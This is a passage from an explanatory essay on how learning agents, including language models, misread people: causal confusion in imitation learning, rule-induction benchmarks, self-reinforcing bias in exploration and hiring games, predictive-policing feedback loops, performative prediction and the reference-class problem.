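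The same thing had happened in an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen expert driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied widely, but the same model did better on all three measures of actual driving. A developer who checked only how well each model predicted the expert would have chosen the model that drove worse, because the misleading connection also holds in new recordings of the expert.

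The proposed remedy was to learn many possible rules at once and then find out which one works. If the model's input contains n separate factors, each may or may not cause the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations of causes. The researchers trained one network to imitate the expert with a random selection of factors hidden each time, so that it could act on any combination. They then tested different combinations, either by scoring the results or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the combinations led to the most different actions.

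On the two control tasks, scoring the results identified the correct causes after tens of attempts. In *Pong* and one other game, the method did as well as a comparable model that was never given the number. Asking the expert didn't work in the games. The method also depends on first separating the model's input into distinct factors, and de Haan and colleagues tested it only in simplified settings.

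### Was it a mistake about causes?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that such failures happen but reject confounding as the explanation. Confounding means that the pattern in the records differs from the one an experiment would produce, as it does with the reminders. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, the model had access to everything that influenced the expert, so no hidden factor could confound the data. With enough varied demonstrations and a flexible enough model, plain behavioural cloning would recover the expert's rule.

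They attribute the problem to feedback. When a model brakes by mistake, its next input shows it braking, which makes it brake again. It soon reaches situations the expert never encountered, so the recordings don't show how to recover. A model that makes a mistake in 0.1% of the recorded situations should make about 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps, but in the worst case the number grows with the square of the number of steps and reaches 10.

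The two accounts lead to different remedies. If feedback is the problem, a developer can collect more varied demonstrations, including some in which the driver brakes with a broken light, or use a simulator to find out where the model will go wrong, as Spencer and colleagues propose. If a hidden factor influences both the expert and what the model sees, no number of demonstrations is enough. Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues would be right in that case.

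*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests imitation when a hidden factor affects both what the expert does and what the imitator observes. In one task, a simulated robot ant has to find its way through a maze. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, but the imitator has only a compass. A hidden wind pushes the ant and also disturbs the compass. The imitator may learn that the expert turns right when the compass points east, although an eastward gust causes both the turn and the reading. If it follows that rule after the wind changes, it turns into walls.

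Across a set of such tasks, imitators that used every reading almost never succeeded. Two new methods that left out misleading readings, such as the compass, reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Leaving them out was not enough, though. An older method that also left them out reached 89% of the expert's rate in a medium-sized maze, but only 71% in a large one and 31% when a humanoid robot replaced the ant, because small errors accumulated. The methods also need a diagram of what influences what. Researchers who built the maze can supply one, but an agent that watches people in an office usually has none.

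### What the recordings leave out

People teaching a robot can create the same confusion by accident. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It would then succeed in every lesson but fail once someone put the bowl away.

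An agent can be wrong about what someone wants for the same reason it can be wrong about why someone brakes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes such errors in systems that infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples. The errors occurred in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of choices.

Later remedies all add something the recordings don't contain. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes in advance that the previous action is the misleading factor, so its method is simpler than de Haan and colleagues' and the model never has to try anything out during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) lets the researcher choose the situations in which demonstrations start and uses the results to hide misleading observations, though it tested this on only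 two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the human expert was looking. A driver looks at the pedestrian before she brakes, so her gaze gives evidence about her reasons that her braking doesn't.

These methods have not solved the problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that many leading driving systems still combine the car's own motion with the view of the road at an early stage, which lets them plan from the motion alone.

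Some developers hoped that a model would identify causes better if it reasoned about them in words. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this on five small open models that can interpret video, with one to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on recordings of traffic accidents, with and without a step in which it explained how removing the cause would have prevented the accident. They then hid parts of the video and checked whether the model changed its decision to stop, slow down or keep going.

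People changed their decisions mostly when the researchers hid the object that caused the accident. Most of the models changed theirs about as often whatever was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with the explanation step, changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52% when part of the background was hidden. The step mainly made the models more cautious. On videos of driving without accidents, the same model chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% when trained without the step. Larger models may do better, but the result shows that a model can give a causal explanation without using the cause to decide.

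### How far does the rule reach?

An agent can learn a rule that is too broad or too narrow even when its records are representative and there are no confounders. Suppose a colleague has declined four meetings, all on Fridays. The agent could conclude that she declines Friday meetings, that she declines meetings in general, or that she declines Friday meetings with one particular client.

How strongly the refusals support the Friday rule depends on how the assistant got its records. If she had the same number of invitations on each of the five working days and declined without regard to the day, the chance that all four refusals would fall on a Friday is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, so the rule has good support. It lacks that support if the records cover only Fridays, as they did for the colleague with eight invitations.

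Researchers have tested whether language models find rules of the right breadth, mostly with artificial rules about shapes, weapons, card games and invented animals. None of the tests described here concerns how people behave. Artificial rules are useful because the researchers know the right answer and a model is unlikely to have read it. But people make exceptions, and an assistant may not have seen enough of someone to identify the rule. An assistant also has a great deal of background knowledge about people, which may help it or replace what it has observed. The tests therefore show which mistakes models can make, but not how often assistants make them about their users.

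*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares language models with people on an experiment from psychology. Participants see sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and learn from feedback which ones are "wudsy". The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in the set". Across four experiments, language models matched the way people learned such rules at least as well as the best Bayesian models did. But the language models seemed to use different rules from the Bayesian models, so similar answers can come from different rules.

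### Getting it right without knowing the rule

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) designed a test called Hero's Journey around the difference between using a rule and stating it. In a text adventure, a hero has to defeat a guardian and reads accounts of earlier heroes who succeeded. In four of the eight tasks, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon works. For example, the class may set the weapon's size and the role its colour, or the class may set the size unless the guardian has one particular role. In the other four tasks, the class and role determine which extra steps the hero must take and in what order. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule.

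The researchers scored each model's efficiency from 0, if it failed or had to try every option, to 1, if it succeeded on the first attempt. They also asked each model to state the rule and had another language model grade the answer. The table shows the averages over the four tasks of each kind.

| | Weapons: success | Weapons: stating the rule | Steps: success | Steps: stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
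| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On the weapon tasks, the two best models were as successful as people but much worse at stating the rule. The comparison is only rough, because just seven people took part and each tried one version of each task.

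Some of the models' success comes from finding the rule. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of useful accounts, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on most tasks rose until there were enough accounts to identify the rule, then levelled off. But in one weapon task, where the class determined whether the role controlled size or colour, the scores peaked early and then fell, closely matching the success rate of picking at random among the weapons mentioned in the accounts. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.35 on this task but 0 for stating its rule, so it was probably copying weapons from the accounts.

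Copying past behaviour works as long as new cases resemble old ones. An assistant that repeats last month's arrangements for a client may get them right every time while the client is still abroad, even if it has not learned that the arrangements depend on this.

GPT-5.4-mini did better when it only had to name the right weapon or steps than when it had to carry out the whole sequence, so identifying the right answer did not guarantee success.

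### When longer reasoning hurts

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering were worse at inferring rules from examples. They showed models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were familiar and others were invented, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

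Most models stated more than 90% of the familiar rules correctly. On the invented rules, the reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini) did worse than the models without extended reasoning in all four games. On one of the invented chess rules, for example, the reasoning models scored below 25%, while models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 55% and 65%.

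Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how errors build up:

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

eₖ is the error in the model's belief after step k, and γₖ is how far the belief moves at that step. αₖ measures how well the model's question to itself bears on the problem, and εₖ is random error in its answer. If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, each step halves the existing error. If α is −0.5, because the question is misleading, each step increases the error by a quarter. They conclude that longer reasoning first reduces the total error and then increases it. This requires something to change along the way, such as later questions being worse than earlier ones. If γ and the typical quality of the questions stay constant, the expected squared error in this formula moves in only one direction.

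Model size may also explain part of the gap, since the versions of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ had 32 billion parameters and Grok-3-Mini is a small model too. Size is less likely to explain the result for o3. The findings are good evidence that reasoning did not reliably help these models in 2025, but weaker evidence that reasoning caused the worse results.

### Do models choose the simplest explanation?

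Several rules may explain everything an agent has seen, and some may be needlessly complicated. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models incomplete descriptions of invented categories, along with observations to explain. They counted an answer as valid if it explained every observation, and as fully correct only if it was also the simplest.

Suppose we learn that some rats and squirrels are mammals, and we already know that both are rodents. "All rodents are mammals" explains this in one statement. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" also explain it, but they take two statements and don't predict whether a beaver is a mammal. An assistant makes a similar mistake of generalising too narrowly if it notes separately that a colleague declines meetings on 3, 10 and 17 May and misses that all three are Fridays.

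All the models first tested were right more than 80% of the time when one fact was missing and the set of categories was simple. With several missing facts and one more level of categories, accuracy fell below 50% for every model except GPT-4o. With four levels, the models still gave valid answers at least 20% of the time but hardly ever found the simplest one. A revised version of the study adds o3 and GPT-5.4, which both did consistently better than the older Llama 3 70B, so extended reasoning does not always hurt performance. But they too gave valid answers more often than they found the simplest ones.

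GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are the newest models in these tests of rule induction, so the scores may not hold for models from late 2026. The closest evidence on those later models comes from HorizonBench, where GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon often failed to infer a changed preference from an event in a simulated user's life.

One common error among models in Sun and Saparov's test was to reverse a rule, for example by inferring that all mammals are cats when the evidence showed that all cats are mammals. Other models repeated the observations as if they were an explanation. Reversing a rule about people can be unfair as well as wrong. Even if every part-time employee declines Friday meetings, someone who declines them may well work full time.

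In this test, the simplest explanation is right by design, because the researchers chose a fact, hid it and produced the observations from it. People's behaviour isn't designed this way, so its simplest explanation may be wrong. A colleague may decline Friday meetings in spring because of childcare and in autumn because of a new contract. The rule "she keeps Fridays free" correctly predicts her refusals in both seasons, but it also predicts refusals in summer, when she may be available.

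## How do an agent's own decisions distort what it learns about people?

Suppose the scheduling assistant concludes that a colleague declines Friday meetings and stops inviting her to them. Her son starts school in September and she could now come, but nobody asks her, so the record stays at seven refusals out of eight invitations. The assistant's own decision has prevented the observations that would have corrected its conclusion, whereas at the support desk, users decided whether to write in.

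An agent's decisions can distort what it learns about people whenever it sees results only for the people it chooses. An employer, for example, learns how well its new staff do the job, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done it. Such an agent has to divide its choices between exploitation (choosing what looks best on the evidence so far) and exploration (choosing an option to learn about it).

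### One unlucky result

Suppose applicants come from four groups, and 90% of the people in each would succeed in the job. A hiring agent tries one person from each group. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so there is a 34% chance that at least one fails. If the agent then stops hiring from that person's group, it never learns that the group is as able as the others.

Overestimating a group, by contrast, tends to correct itself. If only half of a group would succeed but the first person hired does well, the agent hires more of its members and soon sees some fail. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates. The organisational scholars Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot-stove effect.

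An agent can also misjudge a group without any bad luck. Suppose it estimates each group's success rate with Laplace's rule and always hires from the group with the highest estimate, staying with its current group if there is a tie. All four groups start at 0.5. The agent leaves its first group only if that group's failures ever outnumber its successes. If the group's success rate is 90%, the chance of this is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. Otherwise, the agent never tries the remaining groups, and its estimate for each of them stays at 0.5.

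### People do this too

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths asked whether this process alone can create a stereotype. They modelled it with Thompson sampling, a standard method that does explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each group's success rate, draws one random value from each, and chooses the group with the highest draw. It then updates that group's distribution with the result. The table shows what happens to one group before the agent tries the other three.

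| Results for the group so far | Estimated success rate | Chance that the agent chooses it next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 25% |
| One success | 0.67 | 40% |
| Two successes | 0.75 | 50% |
| Eight successes | 0.90 | 75% |
| One failure | 0.33 | 10% |

Since most interactions succeed, an agent usually comes to favour a group it happens to try early. Bai and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds each, in which every group had a 90% success rate. The agent still concentrated on one group and rated it above the others. An agent that met the groups at random made better estimates. Thompson sampling also worked well when the groups' success rates differed (10%, 30%, 50% and 90%).

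The researchers then tested people with an online game set in a fictional city. Some participants played 40 rounds. In each round, they picked someone from one of four invented groups to help their small business, and earned a cent if that person helped. Other participants met ten people from each group, in an order the program chose. Afterwards everyone estimated how many people out of 100 in each group would help, and the correct answer was 90 for all four groups.

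In the first experiment, participants who made their own choices picked their favourite group about 22 times and their least favourite about 5 times. On average, they put their favourite at 86 and their least favourite at 42. The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, added people who only watched an earlier player's choices and results.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Highest-ranked group | Second | Third | Lowest-ranked group |
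|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Watched someone else's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Met each group equally often | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Even people who met every group equally often showed some gap, probably because the researchers ranked each participant's groups before averaging. Choosing clearly widened the gap in both experiments, but by less in the second.

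The people who only watched saw slightly larger differences between the groups than the people who chose did. The false impression therefore came from the uneven sample and did not depend on making the choices. By the same reasoning, a new agent trained on an old agent's records could learn the old agent's errors before making any decisions of its own.

### The hiring game

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar game. The model acts as a consultant who fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model chooses one and learns at once whether the hire succeeded. Unknown to the model, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

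The jobs fall into four types, according to how competent and how warm people expect someone in that job to be. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers rank high only on competence and childcare aides only on warmth. To measure how far a player sorted the groups into different types of job, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index:

SI = average over groups and games of (2 − H), where H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

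Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type j, and H is the entropy of those shares. Entropy is 2 if the hires are spread evenly over the four job types, 1 if split equally between two, and 0 if all in one. The index therefore runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete segregation.

The last column of the table converts each score into an equivalent split, in which one type of job has the share shown and the other three have equal shares of the rest.

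| Who made the choices | Stratification index | Equivalent share of a group's hires in one type of job |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

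Random assignment scores above zero because 40 random hires rarely split evenly. The figure for people comes from 200 online participants in an earlier study by Bai and colleagues. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

### Did the models learn the bias in the game?

A model might favour Tufas as doctors because of associations with the name in its training data. If so, it should give Tufas the same jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues compared the jobs each group received in different games, on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (no overlap). The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group given mostly doctor jobs in one game might be given janitor jobs in the next. The models must have learned most of the pattern from the results within each game.

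A comparison with real groups supports this reading. It replaced the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group. GPT-4o, answering directly, still sorted heavily, with an index of 1.52, but the variation between games was only 0.14. When a model relies on stereotypes from its training, it makes nearly the same assignments each time.

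In a further check, the models filled single vacancies without having seen any results. Over 400 such hires, every model scored below 0.25, the score for random assignment over 40 hires. Wu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models had no initial associations. But random choices even out over more hires, so the baseline for 400 should be only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly. Its assignments also varied less between games than any other model's, at 0.30, so part of its very high index may reflect preferences it had from the start.

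### Why did newer and larger models do worse?

In every model family the researchers tested, newer or larger models sorted the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias made up of separate questions, tended to do worse in the game, so a developer who relied on BBQ would have thought the problem was shrinking.

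Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. A weak model may choose more or less at random, while a stronger one hires another Tufa doctor because the last one succeeded. On this account, the older models looked fair because they made little use of past results, and their low scores are not evidence that they would treat people fairly in a task they understood.

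The word "precise" may overstate the stronger models' accuracy. In another version of the game, each group was best at a different type of job, with success rates of 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% across the four types. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed in a given job. The models picked the best group 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They did no better after 80 rounds.

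The differences were small, so even a careful learner would have struggled. An agent that spread 80 hires evenly over the 16 combinations of group and job type would see five results for each. If it then named the group with the most successes for each job type, it would be right about 39% of the time. The models fell well short of that. They followed early results closely enough to segregate the groups, but did not gather enough evidence to learn which group suited which job.

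### What is exploration worth?

In the standard game, the sorting does not reduce the employer's successes, because every way of filling the 40 jobs yields 36 successes on average, whether the model hires only Tufas as doctors or rotates the groups.

A rational agent would not necessarily explore either. Suppose it knows that one group succeeds 90% of the time and knows nothing about another, so it considers every success rate equally likely for the second group. Suppose a single hire from the second group would reveal that group's exact rate. That hire has an expected success rate of 0.5, so the agent expects to lose 0.4 of a success compared with hiring from the familiar group. There is a 10% chance that the second group is better, and if it is, its success rate is higher by 0.05 on average. The agent therefore expects to gain 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005 of a success, in each later round from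 knowing the rate. It would need 80 more rounds to make up the loss, which is twice the length of the game.

The harm falls on the applicants. A Weki who would make a good doctor can get work only as a janitor, and the employer can't tell from its success rate that anything is wrong. If the agent's knowledge base contains the false statement that Wekis are unreliable, other software may use it to decide who gets a loan or a flat.

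An agent that simply pursues success will explore unfamiliar groups when its results are poor and stop exploring when they are good. For example, if the familiar group succeeds only 10% of the time, an unknown group with an expected success rate of 50% is immediately the better choice.

### What reduced the sorting?

Wu and colleagues tried changing the model's settings, the task and the instructions.

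| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Slightly less sorting, often not statistically significant |
| More randomness in the model's output | A significant reduction in one of four models, to 0.91 |
| A 10% success rate in every job | Less sorting, but very uneven across models |
| Adding each person's age and education | Index lower by 0.70 on average |
| Adding hair colour and tattoo shape | Index lower by 0.42 on average |
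| Asking for fairness or appealing to values | Some reduction in some cases |
| A bonus for diverse hiring | Below random assignment for almost all models |

The success rate explained part of the result, as the calculation above suggests, but not all of it. With a 10% success rate, Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. The researchers also gave GPT-4o more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, and its index was 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

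In a version of the task where models resettled refugees in different cities, the researchers added personal details such as age and education. Without those details, the average index was 1.13, so the effect does not depend on jobs or on points for successful hires. The details gave the models other ways to explain why a placement had failed. But the index measured only sorting by ethnic group, so a model that began to sort people by age instead would also have scored better, even though it might have treated older refugees unfairly.

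A bonus for diversity worked best because it made an even spread part of the model's objective. Gemini was the main exception. The bonus also gives an agent results for every group, which it needs to discover its mistakes. But when groups really do suit different jobs, perhaps because their members had different schooling, the bonus can lower the success rate, as it did in a test where each group fitted one type of job. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an employer often won't know in advance whether groups differ in this way.

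### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police forces face a similar problem when they use past records to decide where to patrol. Officers find more offences where they spend more time, and those offences enter the records that guide the next patrol.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system for predicting where crimes will occur, to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread across the city and was about equally common among Black and white residents. The algorithm would nevertheless have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, because the police had recorded more offences in the areas where they lived. When Lum and Isaac simulated patrols finding 20% more offences wherever the algorithm sent them, its crime predictions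 for those areas kept rising. The simulation does not show what happened on Oakland's streets.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the loop in 2018 with a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn holds balls of two colours, and each colour stands for a district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they find an offence, they add another ball of the same colour.

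Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and a patrol is equally likely to find an offence in either district. The first district's share of patrols will eventually settle at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime. If the districts differ even slightly, with patrols finding an offence on 11% of visits to the first and 10% of visits to the second, the first district's share eventually approaches 100%.

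The remedy is to count a discovery for less where the police patrol more. Let s be the first district's share of patrols, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds an offence in the first and the second district. Without a correction, the two districts gain balls at rates of s × a and (1 − s) × b. Ensign and colleagues add a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share. The rates then become:

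First district: s × a × (1 − s)

Second district: (1 − s) × b × s

The factors s and (1 − s) appear in both, so they cancel, and the districts gain balls in the ratio a to b. With chances of 11% and 10%, the first district's share settles at 11/21, or about 52%. The correction works only while both districts still get some patrols, because no weighting can recover information about a place the police never visit.

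Residents' reports help because they don't depend on where officers are. Ensign and colleagues found that adding them weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Reports are more useful for burglary, which victims have a reason to report, than for drug use.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

In the urn, patrols change what the police record but not how much crime there is. A forecast can also change what people do. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction and described it mathematically. Let θ be the forecast in use and D(θ) the behaviour that occurs while it is in use. A forecast θ* is stable if it is the best one for the behaviour it produces:

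θ* = the value of θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ*)

Here z is an observed case and ℓ is the forecast's error in that case. An agent at a stable point gains nothing by retraining on new data, because those data support the forecast it already makes.

Suppose the scheduling assistant gives a manager a forecast, θ, of the probability that the colleague will attend on a Friday. The higher the forecast, the more trouble he takes to find a time that suits her, so she attends with probability 0.3 + 0.6θ. The assistant starts with a forecast of 0.2, based on her seven refusals in eight invitations. She then attends 42% of the time, so the assistant raises its forecast to 0.42. Further updates raise it to 0.55, then 0.63, and eventually 0.75, where it matches how often she attends.

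The forecasts converge here because a change in θ changes her behaviour by only 0.6 times as much. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result for when people respond weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error has a suitable shape. If people respond strongly, the forecasts may never settle. For example, drivers might avoid a road whenever an app predicts congestion and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts it will be clear.

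A stable forecast can be less accurate than another forecast. At the stable forecast of 0.75, the assistant's expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19 (lower is better). If it always forecast certain attendance, she would attend 90% of the time and the score would be 0.10. The assistant would improve its score by making her more predictable, without knowing any more about her.

There may also be several stable points. Suppose instead that the manager consults her about the time only if the forecast is at least 0.5, and that she attends 80% of meetings when he consults her and 30% when he doesn't. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 are then both stable. An assistant that starts at 0.2 will settle at 0.3 and look well calibrated against the attendance record. It can't learn from that record that she would usually come if he consulted her, because at such low forecasts he never does.

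### Recommendations that people follow

Agents that only advise can create feedback loops if people take their advice. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people picked candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated language models. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how racially biased the models' recommendations were. The participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations.

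If a company trains a hiring tool on choices managers made with an older tool's advice, the older tool's bias will look like the managers' own judgement. Suppose managers would choose Black candidates half the time if left alone, but 80% of the time they follow a tool that never recommends one. Black candidates then make up only 10% of those chosen, and a new tool trained on these decisions will learn from that lower rate.

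Other employers can normally correct one employer's mistake by hiring someone it rejected, but this works less well if they all use similar tools. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that more applicants were rejected from every position they applied for than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In data from the largest previous study of hiring outcomes, the assumption of independence predicted this rate well. Suppose five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. All five reject her 0.2% of the time if they decide independently, but 30% of the time if they share a tool and its errors.

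These findings are about the effects of tools' recommendations, and do not show that deployed tools have learned new stereotypes from their own hires. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, cites a survey in which more than 90% of companies used AI in recruitment, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the systems learn from the results of their choices. Real employers also wait months to find out whether a hire has worked out, while the models in the game got this feedback immediately. Slow feedback might delay such a bias, but it would also delay the evidence against it.

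Recommender systems get feedback much faster, since a click takes seconds. In 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues showed in simulations that a recommender trained on choices it has already influenced can make users' behaviour more alike without serving them any better. A personal assistant can cause the same problem for one user. Suppose a user searches for vegetarian restaurants for a friend, and the assistant then suggests only vegetarian places. The user picks from these suggestions five times.

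Suppose an assistant offers a user only vegetarian restaurants, and the user chooses from its list five times. These choices are not evidence that the user is vegetarian, because anyone who chose from the list would have picked a vegetarian restaurant. If the probability that the user is vegetarian was 10% beforehand, it should still be 10%. Now suppose vegetarians generally choose a vegetarian restaurant 95% of the time and other people 30% of the time. An assistant that considers only the choices would multiply the odds that the user is vegetarian by (0.95/0.3)⁵, or about 318, and raise the probability to 97%. It can avoid this error only if it has kept a record of what it offered as well as what the user chose.

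## When does a sound generalisation about a group mislead about one person?

An agent can learn false stereotypes from its own choices, but an accurate figure about a group can also mislead it. Suppose complete records show that engineers at a large firm accept 70% of their invitations to meetings before nine. An engineer who joined last month has declined all four of hers. The scheduling assistant has to estimate how likely she is to accept a fifth, and it cannot work out from the 70% figure how much weight to give her own record.

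### Two groups with the same average

A 70% acceptance rate for early meetings fits two different groups of engineers. In the first, every engineer accepts about seven in ten, depending on how busy the week is. In the second, seven engineers in ten always accept and three never do, because they take children to school. If the new engineer belongs to the first group, her four refusals are coincidence and she has a 70% chance of accepting the next invitation. If she belongs to the second, a single refusal shows that she never accepts early meetings.

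Most real groups lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often describe them with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which shows how the members' individual acceptance rates are spread. The average rate is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more closely the members cluster around it. After someone has accepted k of n invitations, the estimate for the next one is:

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

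Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. Under Beta(7, 3), four engineers in five accept between 51% and 87% of early meetings. Under Beta(0.7, 0.3), about half accept either more than 90% or fewer than 10%.

| Her replies so far | Engineers are alike: Beta(7, 3) | Engineers differ: Beta(0.7, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| One refusal | 64% | 35% |
| Four refusals | 50% | 14% |
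| Twenty refusals | 23% | 3% |

The firmly held prior counts for as much as ten replies from the engineer, and the loosely held one for as much as one. Her four refusals therefore make up 29% of the evidence with the firm prior and 80% with the loose one.

When an assistant uses a group average as its prior for one person, the strength of that prior should depend on how alike the group's members are. Having more records makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make the members more alike.

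To measure how much engineers differ from one another, the assistant needs at least two replies from each of several engineers. An engineer who has declined one early meeting declines another 36% of the time under Beta(7, 3) and 65% of the time under Beta(0.7, 0.3). With only one reply from each engineer, the two groups look identical, since 30% of the replies are refusals in both. A survey that asks everyone once can therefore estimate the average very well without showing how reliable that average is as a guide to one member.

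The formula, like the calculation for the detours round the lawn, treats each refusal as separate evidence. Four refusals during one week of flu share a cause, so they should count for less than four separate ones.

### Which group does she belong to?

The new engineer also has a small child and lives ten minutes from the office. Engineers, parents of small children and people who live near the office accept early meetings at different rates, and the assistant has to decide which rate to start from. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in 1866, pointing out that any individual belongs to indefinitely many classes.

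An agent that knows the rates for two groups can infer little about people who belong to both. If 70 of 100 engineers and 40 of 100 parents of small children would accept an early meeting, and ten people are in both groups, those totals are consistent with all ten accepting or with none accepting.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But statistics become less reliable as the class narrows, and the narrowest class contains only the person in question. With one reply from each of 1,000 engineers, the margin of error on a rate of 70% is about 3 percentage points either way, but with ten engineers it is about 28. A person can also belong to two equally narrow classes with different rates. For example, the rate among engineers who live nearby might differ from the rate among parents who live nearby.

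An agent can use the formula above a second time, for the group instead of the person. If the ten engineers with small children accepted three invitations out of ten, and the assistant treats the figure for all engineers as worth ten replies, its starting estimate for an engineer with a small child is (7 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 50%. This way, the assistant doesn't have to choose abruptly between a broad group and a narrow one. It still has to decide which groups to consider, and in 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that no account of probability avoids that choice.

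### How well do thousands of facts predict a life?

If narrower groups give better predictions, an agent that knows thousands of facts about each person should predict well. The best-known test of this idea is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited the children's homes.

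The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and made predictions for the rest. The organisers scored them with R²:

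R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error from always predicting the average)

On the R² scale, perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

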